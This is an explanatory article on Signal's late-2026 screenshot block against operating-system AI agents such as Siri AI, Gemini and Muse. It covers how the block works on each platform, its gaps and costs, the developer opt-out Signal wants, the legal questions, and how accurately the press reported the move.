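If an AI agent never reads a chat, no company can store a copy of it and no government can demand one. Signal's November 2026 update tries to stop agents from reading chats on the screen. Neither iOS nor Android gives Signal a simple way to block only AI agents, so Signal blocks all screen capture, including screenshots users take themselves, to keep out Siri AI and Gemini.

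### How the block works on an iPhone

On iOS 27 the block is on by default, whether or not an assistant tries to read anything. Levytam (2026) reports in *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default* that the update, version 8.37, stops both screenshots and screen recordings. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, which draws on Signal's public code, reports that the block also covers the App Switcher, where iOS shows a thumbnail of each open app. Without it, a readable picture of the last chat could stay there after the user leaves Signal. The iPhone app already had an optional setting that hid the text in the App Switcher behind a blue screen with the Signal logo, as described on Signal's help page *Screen Security*.

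Signal relies on the operating system to block the capture. The app marks its content as off limits, and the system leaves that content out when it puts the picture together. Earlier versions of iOS had no general switch for this, so developers usually placed content inside the kind of field used for passwords, which iOS keeps out of screenshots. When Pogorelec took a screenshot in the updated app, the image showed only Signal's logo on a white background. An assistant that uses the same kind of capture would presumably get the same image.

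Signal's Block Siri AI setting is in the app's privacy settings, where users can turn it off. They can also pause it for ten minutes, as Levytam notes. The pause is sensible because someone who wants a single screenshot doesn't have to remember to turn the protection back on. The setting's name slightly overstates the protection, though, because it blocks all screen capture but not Siri AI's other routes to information.

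### Why Android works differently

An Android app can block screen capture by setting a marker called FLAG_SECURE on its windows. Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities* explains that Android then prevents screenshots of those windows and won't show them on a non-secure display. Signal's Android app already offered this as an option called Screen security. Since the November update, the app turns the option on automatically when it detects an assistant asking to read the screen. After that, nobody can take a screenshot in Signal on that phone until the user turns the setting off.

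Signal could have turned Screen security on for everyone, as it did with the iPhone block. It decided against this because, on many Android phones other than Google's Pixels, Signal can't reliably detect an attempt to take a screenshot when screenshots are disabled. The attempt would fail without explanation, which would confuse people.

Signal's block turns on only when an assistant tries to capture the screen, so it has less margin for error than one that is always on. Signal has to detect the attempt, and Whittaker promises the protection only on versions of Android where it can. The setting also has to take effect before the assistant captures the screen. The advantage is that Android users who never open an assistant can still take screenshots. Users who don't want to rely on detection can turn on the same setting, Screen security, in advance.

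When the setting comes on automatically, a prompt offers to turn it off. According to anoni.net's reading of the code, that prompt then doesn't reappear for 90 days. This means fewer interruptions, but it is less protective than the ten-minute pause on iPhones. If the protection also stays off for those 90 days, someone who turned it off to save one message could leave their chats open to Gemini the whole time without a reminder.

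### Microsoft Recall and the block of 2025

Signal first used this method against Recall, which Microsoft announced on 20 May 2024. Recall takes screenshots, and software saves the text in each one to a database on the computer so that the user can search it later. Pogorelec points out that the database may retain text from messages that their sender had set to disappear.

Microsoft withdrew Recall after an outcry over security and spent most of a year revising it. In May 2025, Thurrott's *Signal Windows App Now Protects Conversations From Screenshots by Default* reported that Recall had just started to reach Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers built for AI, and that Microsoft still called it a preview. Users could keep chosen apps and websites out of the snapshots, but app developers had no such control, as jlund (2025) complained in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* on Signal's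 blog.

To keep chats out of Recall, Signal uses a digital rights management flag that Windows programs can set on their windows. The flag is why screenshots of streamed films often come out black. Microsoft promised in its documentation that content marked this way would not show up in Recall or any other screenshot program. Signal set the flag by default on Windows 11, and anyone who tries to capture a chat there gets a blank frame, according to SecurityWeek's *Signal Adds Screenshot-Blocker to Thwart ‘Windows Recall’*.

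Signal's new block uses the same method as its block on Recall, which cut off a constant flow of screenshots into an archive. But Apple says Siri AI reads the screen only on request, so the new block stops iPhone owners from getting something they have just asked for. That makes it easier to defend as protection for the other people in the chat, who didn't ask Siri to read it, than as a service to the owner.

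Signal also has less leverage now. In 2025 jlund wrote that if Windows ever stopped being a suitable foundation for private apps, Signal would have to stop supporting it. The threat was believable because the desktop app is an extra for people who already have Signal on a phone. Signal can hardly threaten to leave iOS and Android, where nearly all its users are.

### The Mac, and other routes to a chat

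Signal's Mac app has no block. macOS protects windows against continuous screen recording, but most agents read apps through single screenshots, and Signal has found no reliable way to stop those. It can only suggest that people with macOS 27 add Signal to the Excluded Apps list in the system settings, so that Siri AI doesn't read their Signal messages unprompted.

This gap is a problem because many people link Signal on their computer to Signal on their phone, so the same chats appear on both. It is a bigger problem in the European Union, where Apple offers Siri AI on Macs but not on iPhones, so the block covers the iPhone, where Siri AI isn't available, and leaves the Mac open.

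| | iPhone with iOS 27 | Android | Windows 11 | Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Signal refuses capture | By default | After it detects an assistant, or when the user chooses | By default | Never |
| How a user lifts the block | Block Siri AI setting, or a ten-minute pause | The prompt, or the Screen security setting | Screen security setting, after a warning | No block to lift |
| What else keeps the system's own agent off the screen | Excluded Apps | Turning off screen context for the whole phone | Recall's filter for apps | Excluded Apps |

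Even on an iPhone, a screenshot block doesn't protect data that an agent gets another way. Whittaker says agents "could potentially" retrieve content already on the device through the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files, but she doesn't report that Siri AI or Gemini does this. The sandbox around Signal's stored messages doesn't restrict the operating system, and Signal no longer protects a photo once someone saves it from a chat to the phone's photo library.

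Notifications are a more definite gap. The Android block covers Signal's own windows but not the notifications that Gemini can read through Device Assistance. Users can close most of this gap by setting Signal to hide names and message text in its notifications. There is also no obvious reason a screenshot block would affect proofreading in iOS, which doesn't need a picture of the screen.

Meta's Muse uses accessibility permissions that give it direct access to a window's text and buttons. FLAG_SECURE restricts pictures of a window, so it isn't designed to prevent that. Signal's new block is therefore probably least effective against Muse reading Signal chats, the case that most alarmed people in November.

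Signal's block applies only to iOS 27, but earlier versions are less of a concern because they don't have Siri AI, the assistant Signal is trying to keep out. On Android, the risk is a phone with an assistant whose attempts at access Signal can't detect. Some people also haven't updated Signal and won't for months.

According to Signal's help page, Screen security prevents screenshots "on your own device only". If another member of a group has turned the protection off, or reads the group on a Mac, an agent on that member's device may still read everything in the chat.

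The default still helps because it applies even on the phones of people who never look at settings. In the earlier calculation, a group of ten had a 65% chance of at least one agent reading the chat if each member had a 10% chance of using one. If Signal's default stopped four out of five of those agents, each member's chance would fall to 2% and the group's to 18%. The four out of five is a guess, but it shows how a default that misses some agents can protect a group better than a setting that blocks them all but is rarely turned on.

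### What users give up

Most screenshots of chats are trivial, such as a saved address or something funny to send a friend, and Keverenge put the loss of them near the top of a report on the update. But someone who receives a threat, or realises that a new acquaintance is a fraudster, needs a record to show the police or a court, and may have only minutes to make one if the sender has set the message to disappear. The ten-minute pause on an iPhone is long enough for a person who knows about it. A frightened person who finds an hour later that the screenshot shows only a logo has lost the evidence if the message has already disappeared.

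The block may also interfere with accessibility tools. In 2025 jlund admitted that some screen readers and magnifiers on Windows might not work properly with Screen security on. The screen readers built into phones mostly take their text from the app rather than from a picture, so the new block should affect them less. But some blind and partially sighted people now ask an AI assistant to describe what is on the screen, which is the function that Signal blocks. On Android, Signal may not appear when people mirror their phone to a television or monitor, since FLAG_SECURE also keeps a window off non-secure displays.

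Signal replies that it had no better tool. It recognises what jlund calls "many legitimate use cases" for screenshots, and it made the Windows setting easy to turn off but hard to turn off by accident, with a warning that the user must confirm. The setting applies to one device, so it doesn't interfere with a contact's screen reader. Signal blames operating system makers for the remaining problems. According to Starks, Whittaker wrote on social media that they were adding agents "recklessly" without giving apps good ways to block them.

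This is a fair explanation of why the block catches ordinary screenshots, but it is less convincing for people whose phones don't have Siri AI. The iPhone block seems to apply to any phone with iOS 27, whether or not it has the assistant. Someone in Lisbon with an iPhone 14, which can't run Siri AI, therefore loses screenshots by default and, for now, gets very little in exchange. Signal may have no dependable way to check which phones have Siri AI, and Apple could extend it to new regions with an update. Still, Signal is asking a lot of people to put up with the block for protection they don't yet need.

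### The opt-out that Signal wants

The developer opt-out that Whittaker demands would remove most of these drawbacks, because the operating system could keep agents out of an app and still allow screenshots, recordings and screen readers. She wants the opt-out to cover every route to an app's data, so it would also block access that no screenshot block can prevent.

There are precedents for something like it. Microsoft already leaves a web browser's private windows out of Recall by default, and jlund argued that a private messenger deserved at least as much caution. Google has gone further on one route, the accessibility features that let software read the screen. Android Developers' *Enhancing Android security* acknowledges that criminals misuse these features to read passwords and financial details, and describes a protection in Android 16 that developers can add with a single line of code.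 When a developer marks part of an app as sensitive, Android hides that part from software with accessibility permissions unless the software declares itself a genuine accessibility tool, such as a blind person's screen reader. Whether this would stop Muse depends on what Meta declares Muse to be and on whether Google polices such declarations. But it shows that an operating system can distinguish between programs that read the screen, which Signal says it needs for agents.

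An opt-out would leave Apple and Google in charge. Whittaker's objection to confidential computing applies here too, because each company would enforce the rule against its own agent, and it could add exceptions later. This makes Signal's second demand, for proper documentation, important. If Apple had to specify what the opt-out covers, outsiders could test whether Siri AI respects it, and Signal wouldn't need months of forensic work to find out.

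The companies haven't said publicly whether they will offer one, and none of them gave Smalley (2026) a comment for *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*. The private talks that Whittaker mentions may be further along than their public silence suggests.

### User settings and legal limits

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's campaign, Encrypt It Already, asked for a simple way for users, rather than developers, to keep the operating system's AI out of a particular app, even if that meant losing some features. Apple's Excluded Apps list met this demand. According to the Chinese-language *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), the foundation sees the lost features as a sign that the setting works. The article also infers that an excluded app's contents can't leave the phone with a Siri request, since Siri AI can't read them. If so, exclusion gives users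 some control over what Siri sends to Apple's servers, which Apple doesn't otherwise offer.

Google has met less of the demand. The foundation approves of Google's opt-in list of connected apps but finds the settings hard to follow. It wants Google to let people turn off notification reading and screen context for individual apps.

A user setting is the easiest remedy to justify, because the phone's owner both gives up the features and gains the privacy. It is also the only proposal that has produced a result. But it protects a chat only on phones where someone has changed the setting. A developer opt-out would work on every phone that runs the app, so it would do much more for people who have no say over the settings on other people's phones.

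Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights asks for strict limits on what agents may access, which would presumably have to come from law. A legal limit could protect people who use apps whose developers don't opt out, and a company couldn't quietly remove it in a software update. But legislation would be slow, and lawmakers would have to define what an agent may read and for what purpose, which is hard when companies sell these assistants as able to help with nearly anything. Existing EU law may help, because the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 forbids outsiders to intercept or store communications without the consent of "the users concerned". It isn't settled whether that phrase means everybody in a chat, or whether the rule covers messages that have already arrived. If a court decided that both were true, one member's consent wouldn't be enough for an agent to read the group's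 messages.

Regulators have so far worked on issues other than the opt-out. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office is monitoring Muse and writing guidance on agents, and the European Commission has concentrated on giving rival companies access to Android. Either could still take up the opt-out.

### Two objections to an opt-out

An assistant is less useful if it can't see messages. Cluley, in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*, accepts that some people find it very convenient when their phone looks at the screen and adds an event to the calendar. If every messenger, bank and email app opted out, an agent might be able to do very little. Developers could also opt out for reasons unrelated to privacy. A shop may want customers to see its advertisements, which an agent buying the cheapest item would skip. Smalley's outlet, The Record, reported on 12 November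 that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would block customers from using AI agents. The airline may well be right about the threats, but customers can't easily tell such a reason from a commercial one.

Most of this objection disappears if the opt-out is a default that users can lift. A person who wants Siri AI to read their chats aloud could allow it, as they can now by turning off Signal's block. Whittaker mentions only the developer's control in her demand, but Signal has let users overrule it on every system where it has blocked capture, so it would be odd for Signal to insist on a stricter block from Apple. Letting users override the default brings back the problem of the other people in the chat, but a default that most people leave alone is a reasonable compromise.

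The other objection comes from competition law. An opt-out need not be a step back towards a closed system, though it may look like one after the Commission's July decision on Android. The Digital Markets Act is meant to stop a dominant company from favouring its own services, and an opt-out that shuts out Gemini and its rivals alike favours none of them. The law also allows measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of an operating system. A problem would arise if Google or Apple built a version that kept competitors out of sensitive apps but let its own agent in. Apple in particular has argued that opening iOS to other assistants would endanger private data, and a regulator could test how seriously it takes that danger by asking whether the same opt-out would apply to Siri AI.

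Opening Android to rivals also makes Signal's request more urgent. Signal can study two or three agents and try to detect each one, as it does now. If dozens of companies get the same access, that approach will stop working, and the only practical way to keep agents out of an app will be one operating system rule that binds them all.

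## How the press presented Signal's move

On Friday 20 November 2026, the press covered Signal's move as news about an app. Reuters published a report by early afternoon in Europe, and Deccan Chronicle ran it in India as *Signal Restricts Screenshots To Block Gemini, Siri AI From Reading Messages* (2026). The security press and consumer technology sites followed that evening. By the next Tuesday, Politico was presenting the update as a story about mass surveillance, and Greek and Portuguese sites were publishing their own versions for a general audience.

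The security reporters treated the update as a protective measure. Starks at CyberScoop and Smalley at The Record both quoted Whittaker's phrase "existential threat". In her post, she uses it first for the danger to Signal and at the end for a danger to privacy in apps generally. Starks used the narrower sense in the headline, describing a threat to a "privacy app". That was careful, because people also use the phrase for AI that might wipe out humanity.

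Engadget and TechSpot wrote for Signal users who wanted to know what had changed on their phones. The summary line of Engadget's article, *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* (Shanklin, 2026), described the fix as incomplete. In *Signal blocks screenshots to stop AI agents reading chats*, Kitson (2026) told readers of an Irish technology site that they could allow screenshots again in the settings. Five days after the announcement, TechSpot opened with the same practical news and then added Politico's quotations.

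Reuter wrote at netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights, that the problem was more fundamental than Signal's fix. He cited the danger to the other people in a chat and security researchers' discovery that passwords and links entered into some AI services had turned up elsewhere. Those leaks are a real problem, but they have little to do with phone agents reading screens, and Signal could not solve them by changing its own app.

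Klosowski wrote openly as a campaigner for the EFF. In the opening paragraph, Klosowski linked the update to the foundation's own campaign and shared the "good news" that users only have to update the app.

Politico seems to have done the most reporting, judging by the articles that drew on it. The first-day reports by Starks and in the security press relied on Whittaker alone, whereas Politico found critics outside Signal. Besides Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi, TechSpot quotes Gus Hosein, executive director of Privacy International. Hosein's argument is about theft and has little to do with Snowden. He said that someone who steals a phone today doesn't get access to its owner's whole life, and that "we're undoing all those safeguards by inviting AI agents onto these devices".

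Politico's story also seems to have covered regulators. A Ukrainian version, *ШІ-агенти в смартфонах можуть читати ваші листування* (2026), reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the EU, has taken up the question of data about people who don't use an agent. The example is someone who sends a holiday photo to a friend without knowing that the friend has given an agent access to their messages. Starks left out the danger to people who don't use agents, although it is among the best-supported parts of the warning.

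### The reports side by side

The table also includes two smaller outlets and a community news site. A dash means no judgement was made on that point. The Politico row is based on what TechSpot and the translated versions report.

| Report | Headline claim | Who is quoted | Companies' position | Limits of the block | iOS and Android behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | — | Tiwari, Domínguez de Olazábal, Hosein | Declined to comment | — | Probably "by default" for both |
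| Starks, CyberScoop | Signal blocks AI screenshots over an "existential threat" | Whittaker | No immediate response | No | Partly: "by default" for both, then the Android condition |
| Smalley, The Record | Signal blocks screenshots by Apple's and Google's systems | Whittaker | Apple gave no immediate response; Google and Microsoft declined | Yes | Partly: "by default" for both, then the Android condition |
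| Shanklin, Engadget | Signal blocks screenshots by default | — | — | Yes | Headline too broad for Android |
| TechSpot | Signal blocks screenshots by default | Tiwari, Hosein, Domínguez de Olazábal | Declined to comment | Calls the block temporary | No: "by default" for the whole app |
| Reuter, netzpolitik.org | AI assistants make encrypted messengers insecure | Signal's written statements | No | Yes | Wrong for the iPhone |
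| Klosowski, EFF | Signal moves to block AI agents | — | — | — | Protection "enabled by default", true of both |
| SC Media | Signal blocks AI agents from private messages | Whittaker, in paraphrase | No | Yes, mainly the Mac | No distinction |
| Bot Mutiny | Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents | Whittaker | — | Yes | Yes |
| *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, anoni.net | The block has limits | Signal | — | Yes, in the headline | Yes |

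This section adds two sources to those already cited: SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026), a one-paragraph summary of a report in The Register, and Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026).

### How Signal became "privacy advocates"

TechSpot names Tiwari and his job at Signal before quoting his comparison with Snowden, and only later turns to privacy groups that "share the unease". The Ukrainian version also credits the quotation to Tiwari, and puts the EDRi and Privacy International speakers under a separate heading about human rights defenders. Readers of either article can tell who made the comparison and that he works for the organisation whose app is at stake.

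Skai.gr opens its Greek version with the comparison and credits it to unnamed privacy advocates. Three paragraphs later, it repeats the comparison almost word for word as a quotation from Tiwari, so a reader could easily think that two sources agree. Skai.gr may not have changed the attribution itself, since it may have translated Politico's own first sentence.

Tiwari fits the label "privacy advocate" by any normal meaning of the term, and people from three organisations told Politico that phone agents worried them. "Privacy advocates warn about AI agents" would have been a fair summary of the story. But neither Hosein nor Domínguez de Olazábal is quoted comparing the agents with the Snowden revelations, and the plural "advocates" makes Tiwari's most dramatic line seem widely shared. The label also means that readers don't learn of Signal's interest in the matter until later in the article.

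The Romanian version, *Adio conversații și fotografii private!* (Dragomir, 2026), goes further. It begins with a warning from "digital security specialists", which sounds like a technical finding by people with no stake in it, and then says the situation has become so worrying that Signal has taken measures. This presents Signal as responding to the experts' warning. But Signal issued the warning and announced the block in the same blog post, so the block does not independently confirm the warning. The Greek version has a milder form of the same problem, because its second paragraph presents the block as a separate development.

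Laranjeira's article in the Portuguese magazine Executive Digest credits Signal most clearly of the translated versions. The line under the headline attributes the warning to Signal's leaders and describes Signal as a messaging app known for high privacy standards.

| Version | Who gives the warning | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Laranjeira | Signal's leaders | "Can" turn a phone into a surveillance tool |
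| Greek, Skai.gr | "Privacy advocates" in the opening, Tiwari later | Are collecting messages, photos and emails |
| Ukrainian, *ШІ-агенти в смартфонах можуть читати ваші листування* | Tiwari, with the other critics listed separately | "Can" read private messages |
| Romanian, Dragomir | "Digital security specialists" in the opening | Headline: the phone "will soon become" a spy. Opening: it "could" become a source of information |

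### "Blocks screenshots by default"

This phrase or a close variant appeared in most of the coverage. It is accurate for iPhones with iOS 27 but too broad for Android, where the block normally starts only after Signal detects an assistant.

Klosowski and Reuter put it slightly differently, saying that the protection is on by default. This is true of both systems, because Android users don't have to switch on the detection. Klosowski's advice that users only need to update the app is therefore sound for phones, but not for Macs.

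Starks and Smalley both began with the broad version and corrected it further down. Smalley writes in the first sentence that Signal is stopping screenshots by default for anyone "using Google or Apple operating systems", and gives the detection condition three paragraphs later. Starks quotes the condition from Whittaker's post. A careful reader could work out from either report that the two systems differ, but neither reporter says so. TechSpot, Skai.gr and the Ukrainian version all introduce the block with "by default" and no condition for Android. All three were following Politico, so its story probably used the phrase too.

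Reuter made the opposite mistake, reporting, with Signal's German press release as the source, that Signal restricts screenshots on both iOS 27 and Android whenever it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. An iPhone owner who relied on that would wrongly expect screenshots to work normally most of the time.

Signal is partly to blame. In her post, Whittaker first says that Signal blocked Microsoft's Recall on Windows 11 "by default", then promises "similar measures" for phones. The post also shows a picture of the Android settings with Screen security already switched on. Whittaker correctly distinguishes what the app does on each system, but she does so in a single sentence with the Android condition at the end. A reporter in a hurry could easily misread it in either direction.

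The broad version misleads Android users in two ways. Someone who manages to take a screenshot in the updated app may think the protection is broken, when it isn't active yet. The more serious mistake is to assume that the block now protects every Android phone.

Some reports were also unclear about whose screenshots Signal blocks. Starks describes Signal as blocking Apple's and Google's operating systems from taking screenshots for their AI, and doesn't mention that users lose their own screenshots too. SC Media likewise describes a block on AI agents. Readers of these two reports would think Signal had found a way to block only the agents, when Signal's main complaint is that Apple and Google don't give it one.

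An accurate description needed very little space. One headline from the same days, *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default*, is accurate because it specifies the iPhone. Reuters used "restricts" in its headline, which fits both systems. Bot Mutiny, a little-known site, explained the Android condition and Signal's reason for it in two sentences, more precisely than several much larger outlets. The anoni.net community published the last and most careful account on 30 November, after ten days, whereas Starks had a few hours. The article is based on 13 sources, including the public code of both Signal apps. In its first paragraph, the community warns that the Mac app has no protection and that a contact's phone can still expose the chat.

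### From "could collect" to "collects"

Most reporters described what agents do more carefully than they described the block. Klosowski wrote that Apple's and Google's AI features "can read the contents of apps". TechSpot wrote that agents "can" see messages, pictures and emails once an app has decrypted them. Laranjeira's headline and the Ukrainian headline also use "can". These statements describe access, which Apple itself advertises.

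The clearest case of a possibility reported as fact is the Greek opening, which describes agents as already collecting people's data. A Greek reader would conclude that this was already happening on their own phone, but Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union. TechSpot and the Ukrainian version both explain that these agents have been slower to arrive in the EU, which is the most useful fact in the story for a European reader. Reuter, also writing mainly for people in the EU, left it out.

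Skai.gr's headline, which says only that AI agents on phones raise new questions about personal data, is much calmer than the article's opening. In Dragomir's article, the headline is more alarming than the opening. It says goodbye to private conversations and photos and predicts that the phone "will soon become the most intimate spy", while the opening paragraph says only that phones "could" become a huge source of information for AI agents. Anyone who saw just the headline, as many people do on social media, would read a prediction that the article doesn't support.

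A smaller change affected the word "potentially". Whittaker's phrase "potentially capturing and storing" leaves open whether the capture happens. Skai.gr describes the block as an attempt to stop agents from collecting "potentially sensitive" data, which leaves doubt only about how sensitive the data is. The Ukrainian version omits the word and describes Signal as trying to stop agents from collecting confidential data. Both are reasonable descriptions of what Signal wants to prevent, but they leave out Whittaker's doubt about whether it happens.

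Translation may also have sharpened Tiwari's comparison. In TechSpot's English quotation, the devices can "permanently" spy on their users. The Greek word, διαρκώς, means "constantly". Tiwari may have meant that too, but "permanently" can also mean that the devices always have the ability to spy, which is easier to defend than the claim that they spy all the time.

However, Whittaker makes the stronger claim in parts of her own post, so the press didn't invent it. Starks accurately quoted one of her present-tense sentences, that "your Signal data is captured", but didn't check whether it was true. The anoni.net article handled this better because it repeats the claim that agents are capturing chats but makes clear that this is Signal's account.

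### What Signal asked for and how the companies responded

Smalley's report covered the block's limits well but got Signal's demands wrong. Signal wants an opt-out for developers, but Smalley wrote that Whittaker was asking for one for users. That is closer to what the EFF campaigned for and Apple has already provided, so a reader who knew about Apple's Excluded Apps list might wonder why Signal was still complaining. Engadget's summary line correctly described the opt-out as one for developers.

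Smalley also wrote that Whittaker asked the companies to stop third-party agents from accessing data without users' consent. Whittaker's complaint was nearly the reverse, since agents such as Muse get access through users' consent. Smalley repeated the mistake in the report's last lines, which describe Muse as having broken into Signal conversations. Whittaker wrote that data goes to whatever database or server the agent is using at the time, but Smalley described these as "random". That word makes the systems sound careless, when Whittaker's point was that Signal can't control where the data ends up.

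SC Media's brief called Whittaker the chief executive, although she is Signal's president. It also described the block as part of a wider trend of companies, including Amazon and Walmart, putting up barriers against unauthorised AI bots. Shops have commercial reasons for keeping out other companies' shopping agents, while Signal is trying to protect conversations between people. Treating these as one trend makes Signal look like another business protecting its commercial interests.

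Apple, Google and Microsoft told reporters almost nothing. The reporters who contacted them were fair to record this, and Reuter's article would have been better if it had included the companies' side. But Apple had already published privacy terms describing what its servers do with a request. Neither Starks nor Smalley used them, so their readers got Signal's account of where the data goes and learned only that Apple hadn't replied.
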